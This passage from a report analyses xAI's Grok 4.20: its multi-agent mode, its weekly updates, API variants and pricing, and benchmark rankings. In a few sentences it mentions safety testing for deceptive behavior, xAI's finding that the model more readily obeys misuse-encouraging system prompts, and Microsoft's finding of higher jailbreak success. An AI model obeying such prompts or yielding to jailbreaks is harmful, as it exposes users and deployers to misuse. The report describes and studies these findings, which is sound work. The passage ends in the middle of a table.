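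This favors Grok 4.20 when its agents can search, because an agent that finds a document the others missed gives them something new to check.

### When dividing the work helps

Agents can also divide a task among themselves instead of debating it. In OpenAI's multi-agent feature for developers, now in beta, a lead agent hands independent parts of a task to sub-agents that work at the same time. Each sub-agent's context window holds only the material for its own part. xAI's advice to use 16 agents for subjects with many parts follows the same reasoning.

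Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025) ran the most useful test of this idea in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*. They compared a single agent with four kinds of team on six tests of multi-step work, using nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic in 260 combinations. Every arrangement had the same prompts, tools and computing budget, so each member of a team got fewer steps than an agent working alone.

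On financial analysis, a team with a leader succeeded 63.1 percent of the time, 81 percent more often than a single agent, which succeeded 34.9 percent of the time. A question about a merger, for example, requires news reports and official filings, which several agents can search at the same time. A single agent has to search them one after another and may run out of steps before it finishes.

Every kind of team did worse than a single agent, by between 39 and 70 percent, at planning in the video game Minecraft, where each step depends on the one before. To build a wall, for example, the single agent looked up the recipe, placed the stone and finished in three steps. A team had one agent look up the recipe, another check the supplies and a third build the wall, although only the building was necessary.

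Results on web research, the job xAI mainly recommends its team for, fell in between. Agents that messaged one another directly did 9 percent better than a single agent, while a team that communicated only through its leader did about as well as a single agent. If the unofficial prompt is genuine, Grok 4.20 combines a leader with direct messages. Kim and colleagues also tested a mixed design of this kind, which did 73 percent better than the single agent in finance and 39 percent worse in Minecraft.

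They also found that extra agents tended to hurt once a single agent could do more than 45 percent of a task. This is a rough tendency, since their statistical model explained only a little over a third of the variation in the results. But it fits *GISclaw* (2026), which tested six models on the analysis of geographic data, both alone and as a pair in which one agent planned and the other did the work. Five of the models did better alone. The sixth, a relatively small model, raised its success rate from 52.0 percent alone to 78.7 percent in the pair. If this pattern holds, teams will be worth their cost on fewer tasks as models improve.

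### The missing comparison

No published test compares Grok 4.20's two modes on the same tasks with the same number of tokens. xAI tells developers that more agents give "deeper, more thorough research", but it provides no measurements of the improvement. User votes don't measure the improvement either. For instance, Aigazine reported that the multi-agent version ranked seventh for search on the voting site Arena, but it gave no single-agent result from the same date.

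Outside researchers could run the test, because xAI sells both versions to developers and its usage records include token counts. They would give both versions the same questions and search tools, and let the single agent use as many tokens as the whole team, including the sub-agents. If the team used 24,000 tokens on a question and one agent used 6,000, the single agent would get four attempts. For questions with short answers, the researchers could take its most common answer. For research reports, they would need another method, such as letting the single agent write one longer report and having people grade both reports without knowing which version wrote which.

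Suppose the team answered 80 percent of the questions correctly and a single attempt got 70 percent right. If a vote among four separate attempts also reached 80 percent, the extra attempts would account for the whole gain, and customers could get the same accuracy without a team. If the vote reached only 74 percent, the other 6 points would have come from the agents working together.

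## Weekly updates and Beta 2

When Musk opened the public beta on February 17, he wrote that Grok 4.20 could "learn rapidly" and would improve every week, with release notes. There is evidence of a new version in only three of the nine full weeks between launch week and the release of Grok 4.3, and xAI is known to have published a list of improvements in only one of them, for Beta 2 on March 3. There is also no evidence that the model learned from people as they used it. xAI most likely retrained it from time to time and changed the app around it.

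### What "learn rapidly" could mean

Taken literally, the phrase means that the weights change while people use the model. Software would use each user's reactions, such as a correction or a thumbs-down, to adjust the weights slightly, and the next user would get a slightly different model. Researchers call this online or continual learning. It is risky in a public product because training on new material can damage what a model already knows, a group of users could teach it falsehoods, and users would get changes that nobody had tested.

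xAI could instead retrain the model often. It would collect a week's conversations and ratings, use them for another round of fine-tuning or reinforcement learning, test the resulting snapshot and put it in place of the old one. Between these replacements the model would learn nothing.

A chatbot can also improve without learning. Engineers can rewrite its system prompt, give it a new tool or repair the software that displays its answers, while leaving its weights unchanged.

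Some coverage of the beta leaned toward the literal reading. Basenor's *Grok 4.20 Is Live* (2026) describes a "Rapid Learning Architecture" that updates the model every week from real-world use. The article lists three X posts by Musk and the Grok account as its sources, and the term does not appear in xAI's system card. Aigazine described a weekly cycle of deploying the model, collecting data and learning from it, but attributed this to an X user.

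The system card fits periodic retraining much better. xAI describes a series of training stages and does not mention learning after release. Most of the results are for "the final deployed checkpoint", or snapshot, and a model that changed with every conversation would not have a final one. The card does show that xAI trains on what users write. To teach the model which requests to refuse, the company used a mix of synthetic data and "production" data, which normally means data from a product in use. The card does not indicate how soon conversations are used for training.

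On June 28 Musk made a different promise, that xAI would release models "completely trained from scratch" every month for the rest of the year, according to IANS's *Grok 4.5 enters private testing at SpaceX, Tesla* (2026). Such a model starts with fresh weights, so anything an older model learned from week to week can reach it only through the training data. Full releases followed in July, August and September, but not in October or November.

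### What Beta 2 changed

The Grok account announced Beta 2 at 06:09 UTC on March 3 (the evening of March 2 in California), according to Basenor's *Grok 4.20 Beta 2*. Basenor's *Grok 4.20 Is Here* (2026) was describing the update by March 12, so one reseller's April date must be wrong. The account's post, which lists five improvements, seems to be the only release notes xAI published. SpaceXSI's developer log has no entry for Beta 2, and the news reports give no measurements for any of the five improvements.

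The first of the five changes improved how well the model follows instructions, including those about length, format and what to leave out. For example, someone who asks for three sentences and no table should get exactly that. This change is the most likely of the five to have required retraining, although a clearer system prompt can also help.

Beta 2 was also meant to reduce "capability hallucinations", in which the model wrongly claims that it can or can't do something. For example, it might promise a reminder that it can't send, or refuse to read an attached image that it could read. These errors happen because a model learns from its training text what chatbots in general can do, while the tools it actually has depend on the app and can change quickly. LatestLY took the phrase to cover plausible but incorrect information of any kind, which would be a much bigger achievement, but nothing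 in the announcement supports that reading.

The third item concerned LaTeX, a system for typesetting mathematics with typed commands. For example, the model writes `\frac{1}{2}`, and the app displays a fraction with the 1 above the 2. If the model omits a bracket, or the app doesn't detect where a formula begins, the reader sees the raw command. LatestLY reported better rendering, which the app handles, while Aigazine reported cleaner output from the model.

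Two changes in Beta 2 involved the images that Grok finds and shows with its answers. Grok was supposed to choose more precisely when to search for images, and to be more reliable when an answer contains several of them. Aigazine mistook the second change for an improvement in handling several images supplied by the user.

xAI could have made most of these changes by editing the system prompt or the app. Beta 2 is therefore weak evidence that the model was learning, quickly or otherwise.

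### The record, week by week

The table covers the nine full weeks after launch week and leaves out app features, such as the video uploads added at the end of March.

| Week starting | Documented event | New version? |
|---|---|---|
| February 24 | None | No |
| March 3 | Beta 2 (March 3), snapshot 0304 (March 4) | Yes |
| March 10 | Developers get snapshot 0309 | Yes |
| March 17 | None | No |
| March 24 | None | No |
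| March 31 | A reseller lists the model without "beta" in its name | No |
| April 7 | Revision of 0309 | Yes |
| April 14 | Google Cloud adds the reasoning variant | No |
| April 21 | None | No |

Counting three weeks out of nine with a new version is generous, because it dates snapshot 0309 by its release. Using the date in its name, one day earlier, would leave only two such weeks. Snapshot 0304 is known only from xAI's page for the model, which lists it among the alternative names as an "experimental beta". It may be the developers' version of Beta 2, which came out the day before, but xAI has not confirmed this.

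The March 31 entry comes from OpenRouter, a marketplace that resells access to many companies' models, as reported in Design for Online's *xAI*. It could mark the end of the beta, but it isn't evidence of a new model, because xAI's names with and without "beta" now lead to the same model.

xAI did change the product in other ways. On March 4 it began to offer custom agents, which let users set up as many as four agents, each with its own personality and focus. It also cut the limit on custom instructions from 12,000 characters to 4,000, as Basenor reported, so anyone who had written 10,000 had to delete more than half. Both changes affect the text that the model reads before a question and leave its weights alone.

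xAI may have made updates that nobody outside the company recorded. According to Basenor, Musk said on March 18 that major upgrades were still landing every week. But he had also promised release notes, so updates without them would only partly fulfill his promise. On March 12 he had also announced a Beta 3 with "many fixes and functionality gains". SpaceXSI's log does not list a Beta 3, but it also omits Beta 2, so the omission is weak evidence that Beta 3 was never released. The April revision may be Beta 3 under another name.

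Musk predicted that the model would be about ten times "smarter and faster" than Grok 4 by the end of the beta. There is no standard unit for "smarter", but Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index gives a rough guide to the pace of improvement. The April revision scored 49.3 and the March snapshot 48.5, according to the figures copied in LLMBase's *Grok 4.20 0309 v2 (Reasoning)* and *Grok 4.20 0309 (Reasoning)*.

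### Whether a dated name stays the same

Each request a developer's program sends to xAI includes a model name. Some names are aliases for whichever version xAI currently assigns to them. According to xAI's *Models*, a plain name such as `grok-4.20` leads to the latest stable version, and a name ending in `-latest` leads to the newest one. A name ending in a date refers to one release and "will not be updated". Using a dated name to keep the same model is called pinning.

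xAI recommends aliases to most users, who then get improvements without changing their code. They can also get them with little warning. In July, SpaceXSI gave developers a week's notice before moving the alias for its voice model to version 2.0. It logged the release of version 3.0 and the move of the alias on the same day, October 14.

Pinning should protect developers from this, but for Grok 4.20 it probably did not. Artificial Analysis calls the April revision "0309 v2", and its *xAI has launched Grok 4.3* (April 30, 2026) treated it as the latest version of Grok 4.20. xAI does not use that name. Its page lists one reasoning model, `grok-4.20-0309-reasoning`, with 15 aliases. One alias, `grok-4.20-reasoning-gv2`, may refer to the revision, if "v2" stands for version 2.

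Artificial Analysis still tests v2 and gives its response times on xAI's own API, which lists only one reasoning model for Grok 4.20. The 0309 name therefore very probably points to the April revision. xAI may have introduced that exact name with the revision, since the snapshot was still labeled a beta in March. But the older dated name, `grok-4.20-beta-0309-reasoning`, now points to the same model. A developer who pinned the older name in March has most likely been using a different model since April 7 or later, and SpaceXSI's log has no entry for the change.

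It is unclear how much xAI changed. The revision did better than the March snapshot on three of the seven tests that LLMBase lists and worse on the other four, but some of the gaps are small enough to be due to chance. xAI might have changed the settings it uses to run the model rather than the weights, though the distinction would matter little to a developer whose program starts behaving differently.

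Two names dated 0304 now lead to the model dated 0309, so unless the snapshots were identical, a dated name did not stay fixed to one model. A name can also keep working after its model is retired. When xAI retired the original Grok 4 on May 15, it answered requests for `grok-4-0709` with Grok 4.3 at low reasoning effort and charged Grok 4.3's price, as it had announced in *Grok Model Retirement on May 15, 2026* (2026). The developer's program keeps running, so a developer who missed the notice may never find out why its answers changed.

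xAI does provide one way to watch for such changes. According to the API reference, also titled *Models*, developers can request a "fingerprint" for each model, a code that identifies the system configuration hosting it. A program could save the code every day and raise an alarm when it changes. The alarm would not reveal whether xAI had changed the model or only something in the system around it. The reference also lists a version number, but its sample entries for Grok 4.20 and Grok 4.3 both have "1.0", so that number may not distinguish revisions.

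The French AI company Mistral has a clearer rule. Under its *Model lifecycle policy*, finished models receive no silent updates, but some unfinished models may. By that standard, xAI could change Grok 4.20 without notice while it was a beta. It is hard to say whether it was still a beta on April 7, because the reseller had already dropped the label and the app's status is unclear.

### The cost of a changing model

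Test results go out of date quickly when the model keeps changing. On April 8, 36 days after Beta 2 came out, a model called "Grok 4.20 Beta1" was fourth on the voting site Arena, according to the list reproduced in MUFG's *ArenaAI global ranking of top 40 AI language models* (2026). Anyone who subscribed because of that ranking would probably have received a later version. The votes for Beta1 may still be a fair guide to later versions, but nobody can know without testing them. The Decoder's *Grok 4.20 trails Gemini and GPT-5.4 by a wide margin* has the same limitation, since it reports on the March snapshot. In this case Artificial Analysis also tested the revised model, which kept the lead in avoiding hallucinations.

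Users also lose the ability to repeat a result. A researcher who used the app in February and wanted to check the work in April could not select the February model. Different answers would not even prove that the model had changed, because the software picks tokens partly at random. To find out, the researcher would need many questions. Suppose a model gets 80 percent of 100 questions right in March, and 74 percent of another 100, equally hard, in April. The standard error of the difference, which measures how much it varies by chance, is

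√(0.80 × 0.20 / 100 + 0.74 × 0.26 / 100) ≈ 0.059,

or about 6 points, as large as the drop itself. With 1,000 questions each time, the standard error falls to about 1.9 points, and a 6-point drop would be strong evidence of a real change. Few people who rely on a chatbot have 1,000 graded questions at hand.

The weekly updates matter most for safety tests, because each test covers a single snapshot of the model. Outside testers checked an early version of Grok 4.20 for refusals and deceptive behavior, and xAI ran most of its own tests on the final version. The system card gives no date for either version. The card came out on the same day as the April revision, so xAI's results may describe that revision rather than the model subscribers had been using until then.

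Better instruction following, the first item on the list for Beta 2, can make a model less safe. xAI found that Grok 4.20's improvement at following instructions also made it more likely to obey system prompts that encourage misuse. A company that actually updated its model every week would have to repeat such tests every week to catch problems like this before its users did.

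## The API: three variants, their limits and their prices

On March 10, 2026, xAI began selling Grok 4.20 to developers in three variants: reasoning, non-reasoning and multi-agent. All three cost the same per token, but a multi-agent request usually costs more because the developer pays for every agent. Between the end of April and early June, xAI cut the input price by more than a third and the output price by more than half. It also halved the listed context window to 1 million tokens. xAI recorded neither change in its developer log. All three variants were still on sale in late November.

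### Three variants

Each variant takes text and images and returns text. Developers choose one by putting its name in the request.

| Variant | Name at launch | Current name | Suited to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning | `grok-4.20-beta-0309-reasoning` | `grok-4.20-0309-reasoning` | Complex analysis |
| Non-reasoning | `grok-4.20-beta-0309-non-reasoning` | `grok-4.20-0309-non-reasoning` | Fast, direct answers |
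| Multi-agent | `grok-4.20-multi-agent-beta-0309` | `grok-4.20-multi-agent-0309` | Research in many steps |

The non-reasoning variant would be enough for a program that sorts customers' emails into refunds, deliveries and complaints, since it only needs a quick label. The reasoning variant is better suited to checking whether two clauses of a contract conflict. One of xAI's examples for the multi-agent variant is research into the rules for digital payments in Singapore, Indonesia and the Philippines, which agents can divide by country.

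CloudPrice's price listing, *Grok 4.20 Beta 0309 Reasoning*, uses the launch names. xAI probably dropped "beta" from them in late March, before the April 7 revision of the model. Oracle's release note of March 24, 2026, which announced the model to its cloud customers, uses the shorter names. The software company Optimizely's catalog entry, *Grok 4.20 Multi-Agent Beta (0309)*, lists the old multi-agent name as deactivated since March 27.

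xAI's own descriptions of the variants are not always reliable. xAI's *Grok 4.20 (Non-Reasoning)* lists reasoning among that variant's capabilities. xAI's *Grok 4.20 Multi-Agent Beta* lists function calling, which xAI's more detailed guide to the same variant rules out. All the model pages have the same three capabilities in the same words, so xAI probably reused a standard list.

### What the multi-agent variant can't do

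Developers who already use Grok can't always switch to the multi-agent variant by changing the model name. In its guide, xAI still calls the variant a beta, warns that changes to the interface may break existing programs, and lists several restrictions.

The multi-agent variant does not work with Chat Completions, a widely used OpenAI request format in which a program sends the conversation so far and gets the next message back. Developers have to use xAI's own software kit or the newer Responses API, which can store the conversation on the server so that a follow-up question needs only a reference to the previous reply. Programs written for Chat Completions therefore need some new code. Cloudflare nevertheless shows a sample multi-agent request sent to its own Chat Completions address. Cloudflare may convert such requests before passing them on, or the sample may not work.

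The multi-agent variant also doesn't support function calling, in which the model writes a request, the developer's program runs it, and the model continues with the result. With the other two variants, a shop could use this to let the model look up orders. The multi-agent variant can use only xAI's built-in tools and remote tools that follow the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting models to outside services. The shop could put its lookup function on an MCP server that xAI's servers can reach, but that is more work, and some companies will not want to open an internal database to outside requests.

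The third restriction is that the multi-agent variant does not support `max_tokens`, a setting most models accept that stops a reply at a chosen length and so limits its cost. To reduce the cost, a developer can choose the smaller team, switch off tools or ask for a short answer, but a short answer may still follow a great deal of hidden reasoning. According to SpaceXSI, every API response since April 30 has included the exact cost of the request, so developers can spot an expensive request, but only after paying for it.

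xAI bills developers for every agent's input, output and reasoning tokens, and for every agent's use of xAI's tools. It returns only the leader's tool calls and final answer, so developers cannot inspect the other agents' work.

### How "effort" sets the number of agents

In the Responses API, the reasoning effort setting controls the number of agents, with 4 at low or medium and 16 at high or xhigh. This can surprise developers who are used to setting how long a single run reasons. Grok 4.7, for example, accepts the same four levels and defaults to "high". A developer who copies that setting into a multi-agent request gets 16 agents, perhaps unintentionally.

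The steps are also uneven, since low and medium use the same number of agents and high uses four times as many. xAI does not explain whether the setting also changes how long each agent reasons, or how many agents run when a request omits the setting. Developers who use the Responses API would do best to set the level explicitly and check the cost of a few trial requests.

### Prices and the unannounced cut

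The table gives prices in dollars per million tokens. Cached input might be a long document that a program sends again with each question.

| Model and period | Input | Cached input | Output | Rates double at |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4, July 2025 | 3.00 | not given | 15.00 | 128,000 tokens |
| Grok 4.20, at launch | 2.00 | 0.20 | 6.00 | 200,000 tokens |
| Grok 4.20, after the cut | 1.25 | 0.20 | 2.50 | 200,000 tokens |
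| Grok 4.7, September 2026 | 2.00 | 0.50 | 6.00 | 200,000 tokens |

Willison recorded Grok 4's prices when it came out. The Decoder reported Grok 4.20's launch prices in March and judged them competitive among Western models. xAI lists current prices in *Key Information*, its price page for developers.

xAI made the cut after April 30. That day Artificial Analysis described the new Grok 4.3 as about 40 percent cheaper than Grok 4.20 for input and about 60 percent cheaper for output. Grok 4.3 cost $1.25 and $2.50, according to The Decoder's *xAI drops Grok 4.3 with steep price cuts*, and those prices are 37.5 and 58 percent below $2 and $6, so Grok 4.20 must still have been at its launch price. By June 3 xAI's page for the non-reasoning variant had the lower prices.

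After the cut, Grok 4.20 had the same token prices as Grok 4.3, and xAI's pages now list a 1-million-token window for both. xAI may have wanted one price for its two current models. The match could also mean that xAI was answering requests for Grok 4.20 with Grok 4.3, but when it did that with other models, it published a list of them, and Grok 4.20 was not on it.

The price cut probably made Grok 4.20 cheaper to use than its successor, Grok 4.3. Artificial Analysis had paid $395 to run its Intelligence Index tests on Grok 4.3, about 20 percent less than on the April revision of Grok 4.20, which implies about $494 for the older model. Grok 4.3's token prices were much more than 20 percent lower, so it must have used more tokens. At the reduced prices, the tests on Grok 4.20 would have cost about $205 to $310, if cached input made up little of the bill.

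Programs that reuse a lot of text saved less, because the price of cached input stayed at $0.20 per million tokens. For a program with 80 percent of its input cached, the average input price fell from $0.56 to $0.41, or 27 percent.

When a prompt reaches 200,000 tokens, xAI charges double for every token in the request, including those below the threshold. At current prices, the input costs about $0.25 for a 199,000-token prompt and $0.50 for a 200,000-token prompt. Developers whose prompts are just over the threshold can halve their bill by trimming them slightly.

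### What a team costs

Suppose each agent reads 20,000 tokens and writes 5,000, including its reasoning. These counts are assumptions, chosen to make the comparison easy. At launch prices, one agent cost

20,000 × $2 / 1,000,000 + 5,000 × $6 / 1,000,000 = $0.04 + $0.03 = $0.07.

Four such agents cost $0.28 and 16 cost $1.12, before any fees for tools. The same calculation with other prices gives:

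| Agents | Grok 4, July 2025 | Grok 4.20, at launch | Grok 4.20, after the cut |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $0.135 | $0.07 | $0.0375 |
| 4 | not offered to developers | $0.28 | $0.15 |
| 16 | not offered to developers | $1.12 | $0.60 |

Four agents of Grok 4.20 cost about twice as much at launch as one run of Grok 4, and about the same after the price cut. At launch prices, a company with 1,000 requests a day would have paid $1,120 a day for 16 agents instead of $70 for one.

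In a real team, the leader may use more tokens than the other agents because it has to read what they send. Caching 80 percent of the input, a typical share in Cloudflare's samples without tools, would have cut the cost of the example's four agents at launch from $0.28 to about $0.16.

Tool fees can exceed token costs. xAI currently charges $5 per 1,000 web searches or code runs and $2.50 per 1,000 searches of a customer's own documents. Cloudflare's sample request for the week's news about xAI took 21 web searches, which would cost about 10.5 cents at that rate. The request's 8,087 output tokens would have cost 4.9 cents at launch prices.

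Searching X can cost even more, because xAI now charges half a cent for each post it fetches, including the posts that others quote or reply to. A search that fetches 40 posts costs 20 cents, which is more than the tokens for five agents cost in the example at current prices. If several agents run similar searches, the developer may pay for many of the same posts more than once.

xAI even charges for some requests it refuses. If it catches a violation of its usage rules before the model starts writing, a request through the Responses API costs a fixed 5 cents. That is more than the 3.75 cents for one complete answer in the example.

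Large teams may also reach xAI's rate limits. xAI lists 9 requests per second and 2.5 million tokens per minute for the multi-agent variant, compared with 37 requests and 10 million tokens for the reasoning variant. The 16-agent request in the example uses 400,000 tokens. If sub-agents' tokens count toward the token limit, which xAI does not specify, a customer could run only six such requests a minute.

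### A context window of 2 million or 1 million tokens

xAI launched Grok 4.20 with a context window of 2 million tokens and now lists 1 million for all three variants. The larger figure was still on its page for the reasoning variant on May 8, according to YingTu's *Grok 4.3 vs Grok 4.20* (2026), a blog's guide to choosing between the models. By June 3 the page for the non-reasoning variant had the smaller one. If xAI changed the variants together, it made the change between those dates.

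Artificial Analysis, Google Cloud, Cloudflare and OpenRouter still list the old context window of 2 million tokens. Cloudflare labels the model "proxied", meaning it forwards requests to xAI, so its customers presumably get whatever window xAI allows. OpenRouter lists the reduced price with the old window. xAI may have cut the price before the window, or OpenRouter may have updated only the price.

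Developers who send requests directly to xAI can't count on a context window larger than 1 million tokens, down from 2 million at launch. By Artificial Analysis's conversion, 1 million tokens is still about 1,500 pages of text. Filling the original window with uncached input cost $8 per request at launch, so probably few customers did it. Filling the current window costs $2.50.

The reduction also shrinks Grok 4.20's advantage over its successors. Its listed context window is now twice Grok 4.7's 500,000 tokens, down from four times.

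### The cloud companies' versions

Several cloud companies also sell Grok 4.20, so their customers can use it under an existing contract. Oracle began offering all three variants on March 24, two weeks after xAI did. Google Cloud added the non-reasoning variant on April 7 and the reasoning variant a week later, but does not list the multi-agent one.

Google's listed quota of 540,000 input tokens per minute makes the model's full 2-million-token window hard to use. A single prompt that filled the window would use almost four minutes' worth of quota, so a customer can't send one unless Google raises their quota or lets one request exceed it.

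Microsoft's *grok-4-20-reasoning* describes a more limited version, with a context window of 262,000 tokens and a maximum output of 8,192 tokens (roughly 6,000 words). It mentions multi-agent work, but Microsoft offers the model for chat completion, so this is probably the single-agent version.

In its own tests, Microsoft found the model less safe than others it sells in the same program, with a higher risk of harmful content and successful jailbreaks. It therefore requires customers to add safety instructions to the system prompt and use its content filter. Microsoft warned that these measures would probably not remove all the risks, and told customers to run their own tests before using the model in a product.

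### The May 15 retirements

On May 15, 2026, at noon Pacific time, xAI retired eight models from its API, but not Grok 4.20. The retired models were the original Grok 4, Grok 3, the reasoning and non-reasoning variants of Grok 4 Fast and Grok 4.1 Fast, a coding model and an image model.

xAI redirected requests for all the retired models, not only Grok 4, to newer ones. Requests for Grok 3 and the non-reasoning models went to Grok 4.3 with reasoning switched off. Grok 4.3's price was far below the original Grok 4's launch price of $3 and $15, but xAI warned of "unexpected cost increases", so at least some of the retired models had been cheaper than Grok 4.3.

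xAI did not explain why it kept Grok 4.20. The model had been available to developers for only two months, and its multi-agent variant had no replacement. Grok 4.3 could stand in for the other two variants, since developers can switch its reasoning on or off, but xAI's guide to multi-agent requests supports only Grok 4.20.

The model also remained on sale after the year's later releases. xAI's price page, last updated on October 10, still listed all three variants in late November, and the multi-agent variant's page still offered it on November 22. These listings are much better evidence of availability than the lack of a retirement notice in the developer log. Customers were still using the model after the price cut. OpenRouter's page with the reduced prices shows 22.7 billion tokens in a week, which would cost at most about $57,000 at xAI's standard rates for prompts under 200,000 tokens.

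xAI doesn't always extend new services to Grok 4.20. For example, customers can pay a 10 percent surcharge to have requests processed only in the United States with Grok 4.6 and 4.7, but not with 4.20.

When xAI retires Grok 4.20, the effect on customers may depend on where they bought it. Oracle gave its customers until August 15 to move from the original Grok 4 to another model, three months after xAI's own retirement date, according to Oracle's *xAI Grok 4 (Deprecated)*. Programs on Oracle could therefore use Grok 4 for longer, but any that hadn't been updated by the deadline would have stopped getting answers instead of being switched to another model.

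## How capable the model was: the Intelligence Index and other rankings

Grok 4.20 was cheap to run, but in March 2026 it was well behind the most capable models. Its reasoning variant scored 48 on Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index, which combined ten tests, while the leaders, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.4, both scored 57. Grok 4.20 ranked higher on Arena, where people vote for the answer they prefer. Its index score can't be compared with Grok 4.7's November score of 35, because Artificial Analysis has replaced or revised all ten tests since March.

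### Ten tests in one score

Artificial Analysis used version 4.0 of the index from January to June 2026. Each of its four categories counted for a quarter of the score, as VentureBeat's *Artificial Analysis overhauls its AI Intelligence Index* reported. The table is based on the descriptions in *Artificial Analysis Revamps Intelligence Index*.

| Category | Test | What the model has to do |
|---|---|---|
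| Agents | GDPval-AA | Produce office work such as documents and spreadsheets |
| Agents | τ²-Bench Telecom | Help a customer with a technical problem |
| Coding | Terminal-Bench Hard | Complete tasks by typing commands to a computer |
| Coding | SciCode | Write scientific code |
| General | AA-Omniscience | Recall facts, or admit not knowing them |
| General | AA-LCR | Reason about long documents |
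| General | IFBench | Follow precise instructions |
| Science | Humanity's Last Exam | Answer expert questions in many fields |
| Science | GPQA Diamond | Answer graduate-level questions in biology, physics and chemistry |
| Science | CritPt | Solve unpublished physics problems at PhD level |

In τ²-Bench Telecom, a second language model plays a customer whose phone isn't working properly. Artificial Analysis counts a success only if the problem is fixed by the end, for instance if the phone's data connection works again. Terminal-Bench Hard had 44 tasks, such as recovering a password or training a small text classifier, and the model had to pass every check on a task to get credit for it.

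In GDPval-AA, two models do the same office task and a third model picks the better result without an answer key. Artificial Analysis turns many such comparisons into Elo ratings, the system used for chess players. A model with a 400-point lead should win about ten comparisons for each one it loses. The judge was first Gemini 3 Pro and then Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, so a Google model was grading Google's competitors. In June, Artificial Analysis switched to a panel of three judges.

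The tests within a category didn't all count equally. AA-Omniscience made up half of its category, or 12.5 percent of the index, according to VentureBeat. In coding, the scores of Grok 4.20's non-reasoning variant fit a ratio of two to one. It scored 22 percent on Terminal-Bench Hard and 32.2 percent on SciCode, and

(2 × 22 + 32.2) / 3 = 25.4,

which is exactly the coding score in Design for Online's *Grok 4.20 0309 (Non-reasoning)*, a copy of Artificial Analysis's data.

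### Nine points behind the leaders

Artificial Analysis puts the margin of error of an index score at less than one point, so chance can't explain a gap of nine points or Grok 4.20's six-point lead over Grok 4. The six-point figure seems to come from subtracting rounded scores, since third-party sites list unrounded scores of 48.5 for Grok 4.20 and 41.5 for Grok 4, a difference of seven.

Grok 4.20 would have been much closer to the top score two months earlier. When version 4.0 of the Intelligence Index came out in January, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 led with 51, followed by Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 with 49 and Google's Gemini 3 Pro Preview with 48. By March, xAI had matched Google's January score, but the top score had risen by six points. Scientific American's *New Grok 4 Takes on ‘Humanity’s Last Exam’* reported that Grok 4 ranked first in July 2025, on an earlier version of the index that used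 different tests.

Customer support contributed almost nothing to the gap, since Grok 4.20 scored 97 percent on τ²-Bench Telecom. Office work contributed more, since Grok 4.20 was rated 1,062 on GDPval-AA, clearly behind the leading models and about level with Grok 4.1 Fast, an older and less capable Grok. Both figures come from the blog gu-log's *Grok 4.20 Is Here: Cheap, Honest, But Still Not Top of the Class* (2026), which summarizes Artificial Analysis's results.

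A rough calculation shows how much office work could have cost Grok 4.20 against Gemini. At the end of April, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview was rated below 1,500, so its lead over Grok 4.20 was probably less than 438 points. For its newer office-work test, Artificial Analysis subtracts 500 from the Elo rating and divides by 2,000 to get a score between 0 and 1. If it treated GDPval-AA the same way, and if GDPval-AA counted twice as much as the telecom test, the lead was worth at most

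438 / 2,000 × 16.7 ≈ 3.7 index points.

At least five of the nine points must then have come from the coding, science and general tests. So even if the judge, a Google model, favored Gemini's work, that bias can't explain most of the gap.

### What reasoning added

The non-reasoning variant scored 29.7. Reasoning therefore added about 19 points, roughly twice Grok 4.20's distance from the leaders and three times its gain over Grok 4.

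Reasoning made a large difference on tasks with many steps. On τ²-Bench Telecom, the model scored 97 percent with reasoning, while the non-reasoning variant scored 69.6 percent. A small improvement at each step can produce a gap of that size. If a task takes ten steps and one mistake ruins it, a model that gets each step right 99.7 percent of the time completes 97 percent of the tasks. At 96.4 percent per step, it completes 69 percent.

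Reasoning also helped the model follow instructions. The non-reasoning variant scored 47.8 percent on IFBench, while the April revision scored 81 percent with reasoning. A model that can write a draft and then correct it can more easily check it against a list of requirements.

On GPQA Diamond, the non-reasoning variant scored 78.5 percent, about nine points below the original Grok 4 with reasoning. Many science questions depend on knowledge that extra reasoning steps can't supply if the model lacks it.

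Its worst result of the seven that Design for Online lists was 18 percent on AA-LCR, the long-document test. xAI launched this variant with a 2-million-token context window, so long documents can fit, but the model can still fail to connect a figure on one page with an exception on another.

Some of the 19 points may come from the test conditions or from differences in training. Artificial Analysis currently limits non-reasoning models to 16,384 output tokens per answer and lets reasoning models write as much as their makers allow. xAI hasn't said whether the two variants have the same weights.

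The two scores are easy to mix up. Design for Online has another page, called just "Grok 4.20", that describes a reasoning model but lists an index score of 29. The GPQA Diamond score on that page, 77.6 percent, is also close to the non-reasoning variant's. Comparing that 29 with GPT-5.4's 57 makes the gap look three times as large as it was.

### Speed and the cost of the tests

In March, Grok 4.20 produced 267 tokens per second, or about 200 words, according to gu-log. By December 1, the reasoning variant was down to 144 tokens per second and the non-reasoning variant was at 127, according to Artificial Analysis. The firm's current measure includes the wait for the first token, so if the March measure did not, part of the drop comes from the change in method.

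Running all ten tests on Grok 4.20 cost Artificial Analysis $484. In January, The Decoder had reported bills of $1,574 for Grok 4, $2,322 for GPT-5.2 and $988 for Gemini 3 Pro Preview. Lower prices explain most of the saving over Grok 4. xAI had cut the output price by 60 percent and the input price by a third, but the same number of tokens would still have cost at least $630, so Grok 4.20 must also have used fewer tokens.

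### The April revision and Grok 4.3

The April 7 revision scored 49.3 on the index, within the margin of error of the March snapshot's score. Scores on individual tests changed more. The rating for office work rose from 1,062 to 1,179, enough to win about two in three comparisons with the March snapshot. The customer-support score fell from 97 to about 93 percent.

Grok 4.3 came out 23 days after the revision and scored 53. According to Artificial Analysis, it improved most in office work, where its rating rose 321 points to 1,500. By the same conversion as before, that rise added about 2.7 index points, roughly two thirds of the total gain. In direct comparisons on this test, the Grok 4.20 revision would be expected to beat Grok 4.3 about one time in seven and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, then the leader at 1,776, about 3 percent of the time.

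xAI evidently found a way to improve office work quickly, but it did so in a new model. Artificial Analysis found that Grok 4.3 used about 44 percent more output tokens than the revision, so some of the improvement may have come from longer reasoning.

### Why later scores can't be compared with 48

Artificial Analysis replaces tests when the best models get nearly everything right, because such tests no longer separate good models from better ones. The new tests are usually harder, so scores fall even though the models haven't changed. When version 4.0 of the index replaced version 3.0, the top score dropped from 73 to about 50.

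The table shows the scores of five Grok models under four versions of the index. Some scores come from the differences Artificial Analysis reported between models. A dash means no comparable score is available.

| Version | In use from | Grok 4.20 | Grok 4.3 | Grok 4.5 | Grok 4.6 | Grok 4.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4.0 | January 2026 | 48–49 | 53 | – | – | – |
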